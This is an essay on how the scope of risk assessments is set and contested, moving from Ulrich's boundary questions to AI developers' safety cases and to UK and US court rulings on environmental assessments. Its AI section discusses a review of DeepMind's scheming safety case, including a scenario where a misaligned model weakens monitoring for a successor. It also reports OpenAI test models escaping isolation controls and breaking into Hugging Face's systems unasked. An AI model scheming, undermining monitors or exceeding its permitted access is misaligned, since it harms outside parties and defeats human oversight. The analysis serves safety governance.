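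It had much less reason to discuss whether the state should run such a system at all, since the law had already settled that. Luckett observes that nearly everyone agreed universities had to change, and that people then treated the state's solution as if everyone had agreed to that too. This boundary was almost closed to debate, even though another was open. Before relying on CSH, people should therefore ask who controls each boundary and whether that person needs anything from those who question it.

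The improved policies did not achieve their main aim. In *A 'quality revolution' constrained?*, Luckett (2010) later examined why the system had made little difference to the graduation rates of African students. The outcome shows that a policy can benefit from a wider debate and still not work, though this was not a failure of CSH.

### A special tool or part of every job?

If CSH is mainly for unequal debates, practitioners might keep it for those and use other methods elsewhere. Jackson took this view, and later extended the classification of methods that he and Keys had proposed in 1984. Albakri and Wood-Harper (2024), in *Revisiting Critical Systems Thinking*, explain the classification's two scales. One scale runs from simple systems, which have a few parts that interact in fixed ways, to complex ones, which have many parts whose interactions are loose and change over time. The other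 describes the people concerned, who may share the same goals (unitary), differ but be able to compromise (pluralist), or be in such conflict that power decides the matter (coercive).

Tsoukas (1993), in *The Road to Emancipation Is Through Organizational Development*, reproduces the version that Flood and Jackson published in 1991. These are its main entries:

| | Unitary | Pluralist | Coercive |
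|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | Operational research, systems engineering | Social systems design | Critical systems heuristics |
| **Complex** | Cybernetics | Soft systems methodology, interactive planning | ? |

CSH is the only method in the coercive column, and it covers only simple problems. Tsoukas notes that Flood and Jackson thought CSH could not deal with coercion built into the structure of society. Jackson later placed CSH between pluralist and coercive.

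Jackson pointed out in 1985 that projects can succeed without the kind of social analysis Ulrich wants, which is a practical reason for limiting the use of CSH. Someone who plans delivery routes for a willing client may do excellent work without asking who the witness is. Flood and Jackson's knife study also gives some support to matching methods to problems. The researchers first used SSM, but ran into difficulty because the twelve parties, including shops, magistrates, young people and the Home Office, had too few interests in common to compromise. Flood and Jackson then reworked the study using CSH, but the original project was over, so they could only explore what CSH might have done better.

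Ulrich (2003), in *Beyond methodology choice*, argues that it is a mistake to treat "critical" methods as an alternative to hard and soft ones, because boundary critique is part of all critical inquiry and should not depend on which method someone picks. Flood and Ulrich (1990), in *Testament to Conversations on Critical Systems Thinking Between Two Systems Practitioners*, had already described being critical as staying self-reflective about any approach. Flood also co-authored a different view a year later, when he and Jackson wrote that CSH was designed for coercive contexts. Ulrich would like everyone to learn the basics of boundary critique at school, and all professionals to study it at an advanced level.

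Tsoukas finds a different fault in the classification. Flood and Jackson sometimes use it to sort the assumptions behind methods and sometimes to sort real situations. The second use requires them to know what a situation is really like, although they also hold that systems exist in people's minds and not necessarily in the social world. The problem is also practical, because a manager who wrongly believes that the staff agree will choose a unitary method, which will not help the manager discover the disagreement.

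Ulrich is right that some boundary questions belong in every job, because people need them to choose a method. That doesn't mean every job needs all twelve questions, asked twice and discussed with everyone concerned. The person planning delivery routes could spend ten minutes asking whose streets the lorries will use, and do more only if the answer is worrying. Ulrich's own teaching fits this view. He and Checkland taught SSM and CSH together for twelve years at a summer school in Lugano. Students used SSM to structure a problem, then CSH to examine what their definitions and proposals took for granted.

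Albakri and Wood-Harper report another of Jackson's criticisms, that CSH lacks a social theory of where inequality comes from and why it persists. A practitioner who uses only the twelve questions will therefore understand who has been left out better than why. In the South African study, for example, boundary questions can reveal that people disagree about what universities are for, but explaining why they divide along lines of race and class takes some knowledge of apartheid.

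### Who chooses the people to consult?

To find out who is affected by a plan, someone has to decide which effects count. The people affected ought to have a say in that decision, but nobody knows who they are until someone has made it. Churchman faced a similar regress in deciding how much of the world to include in an inquiry.

The researchers chose the twelve parties in the Lambeth study. They included toy manufacturers, because of an argument about toys that glamorize violence, but not parents or the hospital staff who treat stab wounds. Consulting the twelve might have revealed these missing groups, but only if one of the twelve had thought of them.

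Midgley answers by defining "stakeholder" broadly, to include both people who gain or lose from the present situation and outsiders who can show insiders something they have missed. But the practitioner then has to choose the outsiders. The housing researchers had a clearer rule. They stopped when interviewees gave no new names, though this method cannot find people whom none of the interviewees knows.

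No rule can remove the regress, because somebody always has to make the first list. This does little harm if the list is public and people missing from it can add themselves, but more if the organisers treat it as complete. The person who pays for a study often decides when the list is long enough, and may have reasons to keep it short.

### No test for the right boundary

Suppose two South African officials draw up rival plans for judging universities, one by how many students graduate and the other by how much lecturers learn about their own teaching. CSH gives no reason to prefer either plan if both officials publish honest answers to all of its twelve questions, admit whom their plan neglects, and claim no more than they can support.

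Ulrich never meant boundary critique to do this. Instead, he judges people's conduct by how openly they deal with the gaps in their justification and whether they limit their claims to match. This standard is enough to criticise an official who concealed that a plan ignored teaching, but these two officials both meet it.

The choice between their plans then falls to democratic institutions, which CSH does not supply. Where there are fair elections, independent courts and a free press, that may be good enough. In a private company or a dictatorship, the choice may go back to whoever made it before. Midgley faces the same difficulty. He writes that if a small minority insist on a right to steal, others will have to limit the minority's freedom, but this assumes that someone has the authority to do it.

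The objection is correct. It counts most heavily against people who carry out a boundary critique and then present the result as a decision.

### Why twelve questions?

Boundary critique treats no boundary as final, so its fixed list of questions is odd. Norma Romm's 1995 paper on "anomalies" in Ulrich's approach is part of a long argument over whether the twelve categories are necessary.

The wording of the list has varied. Ulrich's decision maker is whoever can change the measure of improvement, but in the version that Hutcheson and colleagues take from Ulrich and Reynolds, it is whoever controls the conditions of success. These could be different people, as when a finance ministry controls a university's money but a quality committee decides how to measure its success. Someone who used only one version might miss one of them.

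Candidates for a thirteenth question include Goede and Goede's addition about causes and the question of how far into the future consequences count. Ulrich could reply that the existing categories already cover time, since the measure of improvement must apply to some period and a witness may speak for future generations. But if the categories can stretch to include any new question, the list gives less guidance about what to ask.

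Ulrich is relaxed about the technicalities, which he calls initial aids. His suggestions for practice go well beyond the list and include listening to conversations on the bus and noticing when people talk past each other because they have drawn different boundaries.

People can use the twelve categories without believing they are the only possible ones. But someone who has answered the questions for all twelve may wrongly assume there are no others to ask.

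### Criticising people while working with them

Even when a critic asks the right questions, the people in charge may stop cooperating. Critics who want to keep them involved may have to settle for an accommodation, an arrangement that Checkland thought people with different worldviews could live with.

A group of Venezuelan scholars, the interpretive systemologists, think this is a mistake. They point out that past struggles for power produced many of the laws and customs that organisations now take for granted. An accommodation that most people can live with leaves those laws and customs unchanged. The group wants fundamental social change, so it rejects accommodation in favour of continual criticism.

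Smith and Midgley reply that people who refuse every accommodation cannot act to improve anything. They draw on the philosopher Gillian Rose, who called the uncertain ground between two opposed ideas the "broken middle" and thought people should work within it rather than try to merge the ideas. Smith and Midgley take this to mean that practitioners should keep criticising powerful people while reaching agreements with them. The housing researchers did something like this when they accepted a meeting for managers only, but had a team member argue on behalf of everyone who was absent.

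Suppose the Lambeth police invite a youth group that opposes the confiscations to help write rules for taking knives. If the group refuses, officers will go on taking knives without rules. If it accepts, it may win a written receipt for everything the police take, but the police can then say that young people helped to write the policy. Following Rose, the group might help write the rules and continue to oppose the confiscations in public.

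This is probably the best course, and Smith and Midgley are right that the group need not choose permanently between criticism and cooperation. But Rose's idea does not help the group judge how much criticism the police will tolerate, or when a small gain no longer justifies appearing to consent. The group will be in a stronger position if it can walk out without losing much.

### Filling in the form

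People in control can also use the twelve questions to protect a boundary. Suppose the police answer them without consulting anyone. They write that the beneficiary is the community and that the measure of improvement is the number of knives confiscated. They name serving officers as the experts, and a police community liaison officer as the witness for young people. Every question has an answer, but no young person has seen the answers. The completed form becomes a false guarantor, because the police can now claim to have examined their boundaries, and anyone who objects has to challenge the form as well as the policy.

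The police have misused CSH. Flood and Jackson explain that planners must debate their designs with witnesses as well as reflect on them, and the police have at most reflected. Flood and Ulrich also warn that any inquirer can handle assumptions carelessly, whatever the approach. But CSH's questions cannot prevent this misuse, because a planner can answer them all without holding the debate.

Making the twelve boundary questions compulsory might not help. Luckett reports a common criticism of official quality checks, that universities find the outside criteria arbitrary and respond with resistance or "cynical compliance". Universities also tend to become defensive when they have to assess themselves before an outside body judges them. If a government required every police force to answer the twelve questions, the forces would probably all answer in much the same words.

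It would be more useful for young people in Lambeth to answer the questions separately, and for the police to publish both sets of answers. Readers could then see that the police had named their own liaison officer as the witness and that the young people had named somebody else. But the police would have little reason to publish the young people's answers unless a court, a regulator or public pressure forced them to.

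## Can an AI developer's safety case leave out inconvenient harms?

AI developers write their own safety cases, just as the Lambeth police filled in their own form, and they also choose what each case covers. A developer can therefore leave out a harm that would be expensive to prevent or embarrassing to discuss, such as scams the model helps to write, without stating anything false.

### Six choices about scope

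*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants to use an AI coding agent, a model that can write and change software by itself, to produce the robots' code. Anyone writing a safety case for this plan has to make at least six choices.

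The case can cover the model alone, or the model together with the tools, memory and permissions that let it alter code. It can cover one use, such as drafting code, or approving code as well. It can cover deliberate sabotage by the model but leave out ordinary bugs, although a bug can make a robot arm hit someone just as hard. The author also has to decide how bad a harm must be to count. The threshold might be one crushed hand or a hundred deaths. The people who count might be only RobotCorp's own staff, or also the workers in its customers' factories. The case also needs an end date. RobotCorp might stop using the model after a year, but the model's code would remain in the robots already sold.

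Barrett and colleagues want decision makers to record how they framed a decision and why. This would at least document the six choices.

### How developers use safety cases

Developers are still working out what safety cases are for. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It called full safety cases an aspiration because they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear plants. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release.

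The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework allows a public release only after the company has judged the model's dangerous capabilities acceptable. Anthropic publishes reports on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues mention both practices in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Feakins and colleagues found safety cases in both companies' frameworks, though they cite a 2024 version of Anthropic's.

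Barrett and colleagues report that developers do not give customers a safety case for the model as a component. A customer such as RobotCorp would therefore have no safety case for the model that wrote its robots' code when arguing that the robots were safe.

### An outside review of DeepMind's case

In May 2025, DeepMind published the safety case under review, which argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The six reviewers had experience in safety engineering, AI governance and AI testing. Each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in all. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on their draft.

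They first read the case separately and noted their doubts. They then compared its scope with what engineers expect in other safety-critical industries, drew their own model of the system, and traced how it could cause harm.

DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". In another paper it had described it as incidents that would "significantly harm humanity", and said that society should decide the threshold. The reviewers replied that until society agrees on a threshold, DeepMind has to say what it means by the term. They could not assess the claim without one, so they adopted their own: more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

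DeepMind also did not make clear whether the system was the language model alone or the model with its memory, tools and monitoring. The reviewers drew a system with eleven parts, including the person who sets the task and the person who approves the result. DeepMind had tested only one of these parts, the language model.

DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment", but did not specify who would use the model, for what, or under whose supervision. It might have meant use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The difference matters because Google's Android and Chrome software each have about 3.8 billion users, so a bad change to either could affect far more people than a bad change to a research tool.

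The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind meant to include mistakes, or harm from a person misusing a model that was also scheming. They argue that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. If an AI model had made the same mistake, the damage would have exceeded the reviewers' threshold, but a safety case limited to scheming would not have covered it.

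In its text, DeepMind usually referred to severe harm through scheming, but in the diagram of its argument it claimed that the model could not cause severe harm at all, even if the model's aims were wrong. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broader wording deliberately, because it assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm either way. But a reader who saw only the diagram might think the case also covered misuse.

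DeepMind expected the safety case to hold for the model's immediate successors for four months, but gave no measurable conditions under which it would lapse. The reviewers worried that a misaligned model could weaken the company's monitoring software during routine work, and that a more capable successor could exploit the weakness months or years later. They rated the plausibility of this scenario as low to moderate, but rising. The harm would occur after the first model's safety case had expired, and those assessing the second model might rely on the damaged monitoring without checking it.

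The reviewers worked mostly from public documents, so they showed what DeepMind had not specified publicly, not what its managers knew when they deployed the model. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the authors' likely bias toward calling it safe. They judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or meant it only as research. If it was only research, several of the gaps matter much less.

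### The twelve questions applied to the case

The table sorts these findings by Ulrich's questions, which also suggest what else a reader might ask. Answers marked "inference" go beyond what the reviewers reported.

| Question | Answer for DeepMind's case | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Beneficiary | DeepMind, which gains a reason to use the model, and anyone a scheming model might have harmed | Inference |
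| 2. Purpose | Either to support the deployment of Gemini 2.5 Pro or to contribute to research | Review, which could not tell which |
| 3. Measure of improvement | The model cannot cause severe harm, with no threshold for "severe" | Review |
| 4. Decision maker | DeepMind, since nobody else has set a threshold for it | Inference |
| 5. Resources | The model's tools, its permissions and the staff who supervise it | Inference |
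| 6. Decision environment | Attackers, other companies' systems and the people who use Google's products | Inference |
| 7. Expert | DeepMind's researchers and the authors they cite | Review |
| 8. Expertise | Tests of the model, published research, and three accounts of how a model might sabotage code, research or decisions | Review |
| 9. Guarantor | The model's test results, together with human oversight | Review |
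| 10. Witness | Nobody, although the outside reviewers did part of this job a year later | Inference |
| 11. Emancipation | Outsiders can criticise the published case but cannot delay the model's use | Inference |
| 12. Worldview | A model that cannot scheme unnoticed is safe enough to use; many safety engineers would also want evidence about the organisation using it | Inference |

The fourth answer matters most for scope. DeepMind wrote that society should decide what counts as severe, but society had no procedure for telling DeepMind its decision, so whoever applied the safety case had to set the threshold. The reviewers chose 100 deaths. A manager at DeepMind could have chosen 10,000 and reached a different verdict from the same evidence.

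All three answers about legitimacy are inferred from what the paper leaves out. Companies don't normally record whom they consulted in a technical paper, so DeepMind may have better answers. An outsider can reasonably ask for them, but the omissions don't prove that DeepMind ignored everyone outside the company.

### How OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

A developer can also openly remove a harm from its scope. OpenAI used to count persuasion among the dangerous capabilities it tracked most closely. The second version of its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion that April and kept three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

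Under the new rules, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible way to cause severe harm, and it must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also have been impossible to cause with the tools available in 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

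OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the five criteria and referred to its definition of severe harm, but it did not go through the criteria one by one. It added that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including banning the use of its products to manipulate political views, restricting political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating influence operations. It also supported state laws on labelling the origin of AI-made content.

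These measures have some value, but they serve a different purpose from a release threshold. When a tracked capability reaches the level OpenAI calls "High", the company must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. Persuasion no longer had such a threshold. OpenAI also created a list of research categories for risks that might become severe but did not yet meet the criteria. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to that list, but not persuasion.

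The definition of severe harm largely determined which harms the safety case left out. Someone who used a model to swing an election might kill nobody and cause no damage that an economist could price. A threshold measured in deaths and dollars can leave out such a harm, however large it is.

A year later, OpenAI addressed persuasion again in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May to explain how the company meets new legal requirements, including those of California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, as one of four systemic risks. But OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm only for the other three, and has set no risk levels for manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

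OpenAI has a point, since the success of an influence operation depends on who runs it and whom they target, and a laboratory test shows neither. But the same is true of cyberattacks, which OpenAI does test for before release. A test could at least show whether a new model is much more persuasive than the last one.

The two OpenAI documents also set different thresholds for severity. Suppose an AI agent disables a region's ambulance dispatch for a day, and 300 people die. This would meet the governance framework's threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but it would fall far short of the threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*. Even the lower threshold would probably have excluded DuPont's pollution, because it requires a single incident and the pollution reached people through their water over many years.

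### A test that reached another company

Developers leave some people out of a safety case because they assume that harm cannot reach them. In 2026 OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills behind controls meant to isolate them, and reduced some safeguards so that the tests would show the full risk. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got round the controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. They also broke into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to attack it.

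OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained this by saying the company had underestimated what the model could do. On this account, OpenAI was mistaken about what could cross the boundary, and had not decided that Hugging Face was unimportant. The mistaken belief also saved computing power, because the monitoring that OpenAI has since made compulsory for its most capable training runs uses about 20 per cent more.

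The breach illustrates a criticism that Feakins and colleagues had made in March 2026. They found that research on AI safety cases focuses on whether a finished model is safe to deploy and covers little of its development. Engineers judge an aircraft's safety by the decisions they made throughout its design as well as by its test results. The Hugging Face breach happened during testing, before any release, so a safety case that began at deployment would not have covered it.

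OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar gap. For models below "Critical", its highest capability level, it requires security controls during development, but requires safeguards against misuse or misalignment only before release or large-scale use by staff. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that day, named the breach as one of two developments that had shown the growing risk. The other was early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might be "Critical" for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that rating under the existing framework. OpenAI says that by November it was running frontier training without live internet access.

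The people at Hugging Face were affected but not involved, in Ulrich's terms. The harm to them was far below the threshold of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, but it revealed a weakness that could matter in a much worse incident. A developer whose policy ignored everything below that threshold would have missed the warning.

### The case for a narrow scope

Still, a safety case need not cover every harm, and a narrow claim is easier to check. The reviewers credit DeepMind with a clear claim about what its model could not do, which avoided the harder problem of proving that the model's aims were right. They could find so many gaps partly because DeepMind had published a specific argument. They could not have tested a general claim that DeepMind takes all harms seriously.

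Setting priorities is another good reason to leave some harms out. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. If the people who approve a release had to consider both plagiarism and pandemics, they might spend most of their time on plagiarism, which is more common and easier to discuss.

A safety case also does not have to cover every harm. OpenAI has other safeguards for lesser harms, and data-protection law applies to a chatbot whether or not the safety case mentions it.

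This last argument works only if the documents fit together. DeepMind's framework has separate categories for misuse, AI research and development, and misalignment. The reviewers point out that misuse of a misaligned model does not fall squarely into any of them. Each category's team could then correctly say that the combined risk was outside its remit.

Feakins and colleagues raise a problem with harm thresholds. One influential definition of catastrophic harm starts at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which excludes many harms that a misaligned model could cause, such as the psychological harm that may follow when a chatbot keeps telling people what they want to hear. Safety engineers usually start from hazards, meaning possible sources of harm, and weigh both the likelihood and the severity of the harm. Feakins and colleagues ask whether training a model towards the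 wrong goal becomes a hazard only once the damage reaches billions of dollars, and who decides.

Accounting for likelihood can reverse the order of priorities. Suppose one flaw is certain to cost two million users $1,000 each over a year, or $2 billion in total. Another has a 1 per cent chance of causing a single disaster costing $100 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion. A threshold of $1 billion per incident would exclude the first flaw, although its expected cost is twice as high. There may still be reasons to put the disaster first, for example if society could not recover from it, but the developer would have to state them, because the threshold alone does not justify that priority.

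### Telling a defensible limit from a self-serving one

Outsiders can most easily check whether a developer's conclusion stays within the scope of its safety case. DeepMind could have claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro, as used by certain teams with certain tools, could not cause more than 100 deaths by scheming before a given date. That claim would leave out a lot, but it wouldn't mislead anyone because it states its scope. A company that tests only for scheming and then announces that its model is safe is claiming more than its tests support.

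It also matters which other policies cover a harm that a safety case omits. To its credit, OpenAI named the policies that would deal with persuasion, but a policy that takes effect mainly after release is a weak replacement for a rule that could delay it. A good question for OpenAI would be who can now hold back a model because it is too persuasive, and on what evidence.

A developer with good reasons for excluding one harm should be willing to apply them to other harms too. OpenAI says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, yet it kept nuclear risks on its research list. It might answer that a nuclear attack would be far worse than an influence campaign. That reply is fair, but it would be more convincing if OpenAI had said which of the five criteria persuasion failed.

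The timing of a change to a limit can also be revealing. Imagine a developer that counts any incident with more than 50 deaths, discovers a flaw that might kill 80 people, and then raises the threshold to 100. It may have had sound reasons for the change, but readers need to know about both the flaw and the old threshold to judge them. OpenAI published a list of changes with its 2025 framework, so anyone could see that it had removed persuasion. The list does not show whether a model was close to the old persuasion threshold at the time.

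An omission also deserves suspicion if it makes the author's product look safer and the harm falls on someone else. The omissions in Shapira and Zingales's calculations, by contrast, weakened their own case. Barrett and colleagues suggest a related test of whether the simplifications in a safety case are true enough for the decision at hand. By that test, RobotCorp could ignore spelling mistakes in its code comments, but not bugs.

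A developer can also say in advance what would make it widen the scope, such as a new tool, a new group of users or a near miss. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to do this because its safety case relied on its models lacking certain abilities, some of which it was actively trying to give them. A limit that no evidence could reopen is hard to defend, even if it was reasonable when the developer set it.

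A scope could fail several of these tests even if nobody meant to hide anything. The reviewers attribute the gaps in DeepMind's case to the state of the field, and DeepMind had invited criticism by publishing it. OpenAI's unmonitored test saved computing power, but the facts fit Pachocki's explanation that the company misjudged the model as well as they fit a wish to save money. To show intent, a critic would need evidence of what the developer knew and considered, such as a memo in which someone raised the harm and someone else removed it. A critic can argue for correcting the scope without such evidence, and Hugging Face had the same reason to object whether OpenAI had been careless, unlucky or cynical.

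## How do courts and regulators let outsiders contest the scope of a risk assessment?

An objection to the scope of a risk assessment changes little unless somebody has to answer it. Laws on the environment, chemicals and nuclear power require developers or public agencies to answer some objections. These laws differ in who may object, at what stage, and what happens if the objector is right.

### Who sets the scope of an environmental assessment

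An environmental impact assessment is a study of how a project would affect its surroundings, and authorities must consider it before they approve the project. The United States introduced the procedure in the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), and European law followed in 1985. Both laws let authorities approve harmful projects. The aim, as Lord Leggatt explained in the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Finch v Surrey County Council* (2024), is that anyone who approves such a project knows the full harm it would do to the environment.

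"Scoping" means deciding which effects the assessment will cover. For a project on land in England, such as an oil well or a very large farm, it works like this:

1. The developer may ask the local planning authority for a "scoping opinion" on what to cover.
2. The authority consults specialist public bodies, such as the Environment Agency, and gives its opinion.
3. The developer writes an environmental statement, which must be based on that opinion. The authority can still grant permission if it is not.
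4. The authority publishes the statement, and the public can comment.
5. The authority examines the evidence, reaches a reasoned conclusion, decides, and publishes its main reasons.
6. Anyone with a sufficient interest, including residents and environmental groups, can ask a court whether the decision was lawful.

The public therefore joins in only after the developer and the authority have settled the scope. In the United States, the federal agency that must approve a project is responsible for the assessment and decides its scope. It announces at the start that it will prepare a full statement and asks the public to comment on likely effects and alternatives. People whom the project would harm can later sue the agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) reports that more than 100,000 federal actions a year come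 under NEPA and ranks the act among the most litigated federal environmental laws.

### An oil well in Surrey

Horse Hill Developments wanted to keep two oil wells near Horley in Surrey and drill four more. The six wells might produce 3.3 million tonnes of oil over 20 years. In its scoping opinion, Surrey County Council recommended that the company assess how much warming the oil and gas could cause, but the company's statement covered only the greenhouse gases released inside the site boundary. The company argued that the later use of the oil was not part of the project, was outside its control, and came under other regulators. The council accepted this and gave permission in September 2019.

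The company estimated emissions at the site at 140,958 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared them with the UK's carbon budget, and called the effect negligible. During the court case, a council officer estimated the emissions from burning the oil by multiplying 3.3 million tonnes of oil by a published factor of 3.22. This gave 10.6 million tonnes, 75 times the company's figure. Some of the oil would have replaced oil from elsewhere, but Lord Leggatt cited a United Nations report's estimate that each barrel left in the ground cuts world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels. On that basis, the wells would still add 2 to 6 million tonnes.

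Sarah Finch, who lives near the site, challenged the permission on behalf of a local campaign group. She lost in the High Court. The Court of Appeal also ruled against her, by two votes to one, because the majority thought councils could reasonably disagree about whether extracting the oil was closely enough connected to burning it. She won in the Supreme Court in June 2024 by three votes to two.

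All five judges rejected the Court of Appeal's approach, under which two councils could lawfully give opposite answers about identical wells. They agreed that only one answer was legally correct, but disagreed about which one.

Lord Leggatt, writing for the majority, treated the question as one of cause and effect. Everyone in the case accepted that the oil would inevitably be refined and burned. Extracting it was therefore both necessary and sufficient for the emissions, which is the strongest possible causal link. The emissions were also within the company's control, since it could prevent them by leaving the oil in the ground. It did not matter where people burned the oil, because the effect on the climate would be the same anywhere.

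The High Court judge had said that an assessment covers only the effects of "the development itself". Lord Leggatt replied that the development does not exist apart from the human activities that make up the project. This is close to Ulrich's view that a system's boundary is a judgment, though Lord Leggatt thought the council could reach only one judgment on these facts.

His test has a limit. A steelworks would not have to assess the emissions of every car that might contain its steel, because those depend on many later decisions that nobody can predict. The result in Surrey therefore depended heavily on the agreed fact that all the oil would be burned.

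Lord Sales, with whom Lord Richards agreed, reasoned that national governments set climate policy and negotiate it with other countries. In his view, a county council that learned of 10.6 million tonnes of emissions could do little except refuse permission, which would substitute its own policy for the government's. He also thought it disproportionate to make developers collect information that could not properly affect the decision, and pointed out that a new refinery would need its own assessment of some of the same emissions.

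The two judges disagreed about whom an assessment is for. Lord Sales focused on the official choosing between permission, refusal and conditions, while Lord Leggatt also considered the public. "You can only care about what you know about," he wrote, and he held that the information was required even if it would make no difference to the decision. His view is more useful to people outside the boundary, who may want to use the figure in an election or a campaign. But Lord Sales was right that a council cannot do much about world oil demand, and the majority did not claim that it could.

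### A railway in Utah

Seven Utah counties proposed an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that licenses railways, approved it after a review of about 3,600 pages. The review mentioned that the line would lead to more drilling in the basin and more refining elsewhere, but did not analyse those effects fully. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, environmental groups and a Colorado county challenged the approval and won in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The court held that the Board could not ignore drilling and refining just because it had no power over them.

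The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0 on 29 May 2025, with Justice Gorsuch taking no part (SCOTUSblog). Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of the eight, reasoned that courts owe agencies substantial deference on what a review should contain, and that NEPA does not require an agency to study other projects that are separate in time or place from the one it is approving. In a passage quoted in E&E News' *The Supreme Court goes after NEPA*, he wrote that agencies need to analyse only impacts for which their own decision would be at least partly responsible. Greenberg Traurig's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision Limits NEPA Review Scope* highlights his argument that a separate project breaks the chain of causation even if it is foreseeable.

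He let reviews extend beyond the land beside the track. If the railway polluted a river and killed fish many miles downstream, that would still be an effect of the railway.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, agreed with the result on narrower grounds. She reasoned that the Board did not have to study the harms other people might cause with the oil the railway carried, because it had no legal power to refuse the railway over those harms. The law firm Fredrikson notes that she thought the outcome followed from the court's earlier decisions and did not accept the majority's description of what it was deciding.

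### Where does a project end?

Both cases depended on this question. The British majority required the assessment to cover the burning of the oil in engines, because the oil was certain to be refined and then burned. The American majority did not require an assessment to cover the effects of other people's projects, so the railway's assessment could leave out refining and everything after it.

The facts explain part of the difference. A well produces oil, while a railway carries what others decide to produce, and there was no agreement on how much drilling the line would cause. But the judges also disagreed about principle. Justice Sotomayor reasoned from what the Board could lawfully do with the information. Lord Sales had made a similar argument about the council in the London case, but it was rejected.

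English and American courts differ on who decides which effects an assessment must cover. In England, this is largely a question of law, so an objector can win by showing that the council misread the law. In the United States, the objector has to show that the agency's choice was unreasonable, which is much harder.

### After the two judgments

The Finch ruling soon affected other projects, and *The Latest on Scope 3 Emissions* (Tromans, David and Keating, 2025) traces those effects up to December 2025. (Tromans and Keating acted in the case for the Office for Environmental Protection, a public watchdog that intervened without taking sides.) The government suspended assessments of offshore oil and gas projects from August 2024 to June 2025 while it wrote new guidance. Developers must now start from the assumption that all the oil and gas they extract will be burned. They may argue that their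 oil would replace imports only if they have evidence, and only to put the emissions in context. A Scottish court ruled in 2025 that ministers and regulators had unlawfully approved two North Sea fields, Rosebank and Jackdaw, and the companies submitted new assessments later that year.

Later disputes concerned farms. In 2025 a judge found that Shropshire's planners had approved sheds for 200,000 chickens without considering the effects of farmers spreading the waste on fields after a digester had processed it. In Norfolk, a council had left climate effects out of its assessment of a proposal for 14,000 pigs and 714,000 chickens. After the Finch ruling, its planning officer advised that at least some emissions could be measured, including those from producing feed, and the committee refused permission.

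However, the authority still decides how to judge a harm once it is in the assessment. In another 2025 case, about a gas-fired power station on Teesside, a campaigner named Boswell argued that the minister had to compare the station's 20 million tonnes of emissions with a benchmark such as a carbon budget. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that Finch concerned what an assessment must cover, and that the minister could decide how to judge the significance of its contents.

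The choice of comparison strongly affects how large a project's emissions look. Campaigners estimated that Rosebank would lead to more than 200 million tonnes of emissions, which is more than the 700 million people in the world's 28 low-income countries produce in a year. Tromans and colleagues remark that no developer would choose this comparison. A developer would rather compare the figure with global emissions, which would make it look tiny, but the new offshore guidance says that such a comparison is not enough by itself.

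In the United States, the Seven County ruling gave agencies more freedom to narrow their reviews. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, read it as also excusing agencies from studying effects outside their control. The ruling also weakened the remedy. According to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, a court can find a review inadequate and still leave the project's approval in force while the agency does more work. In the same year, the White House withdrew the NEPA regulations that had guided all federal agencies, leaving each to rely on its own procedures.

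### Asbestos already in the walls

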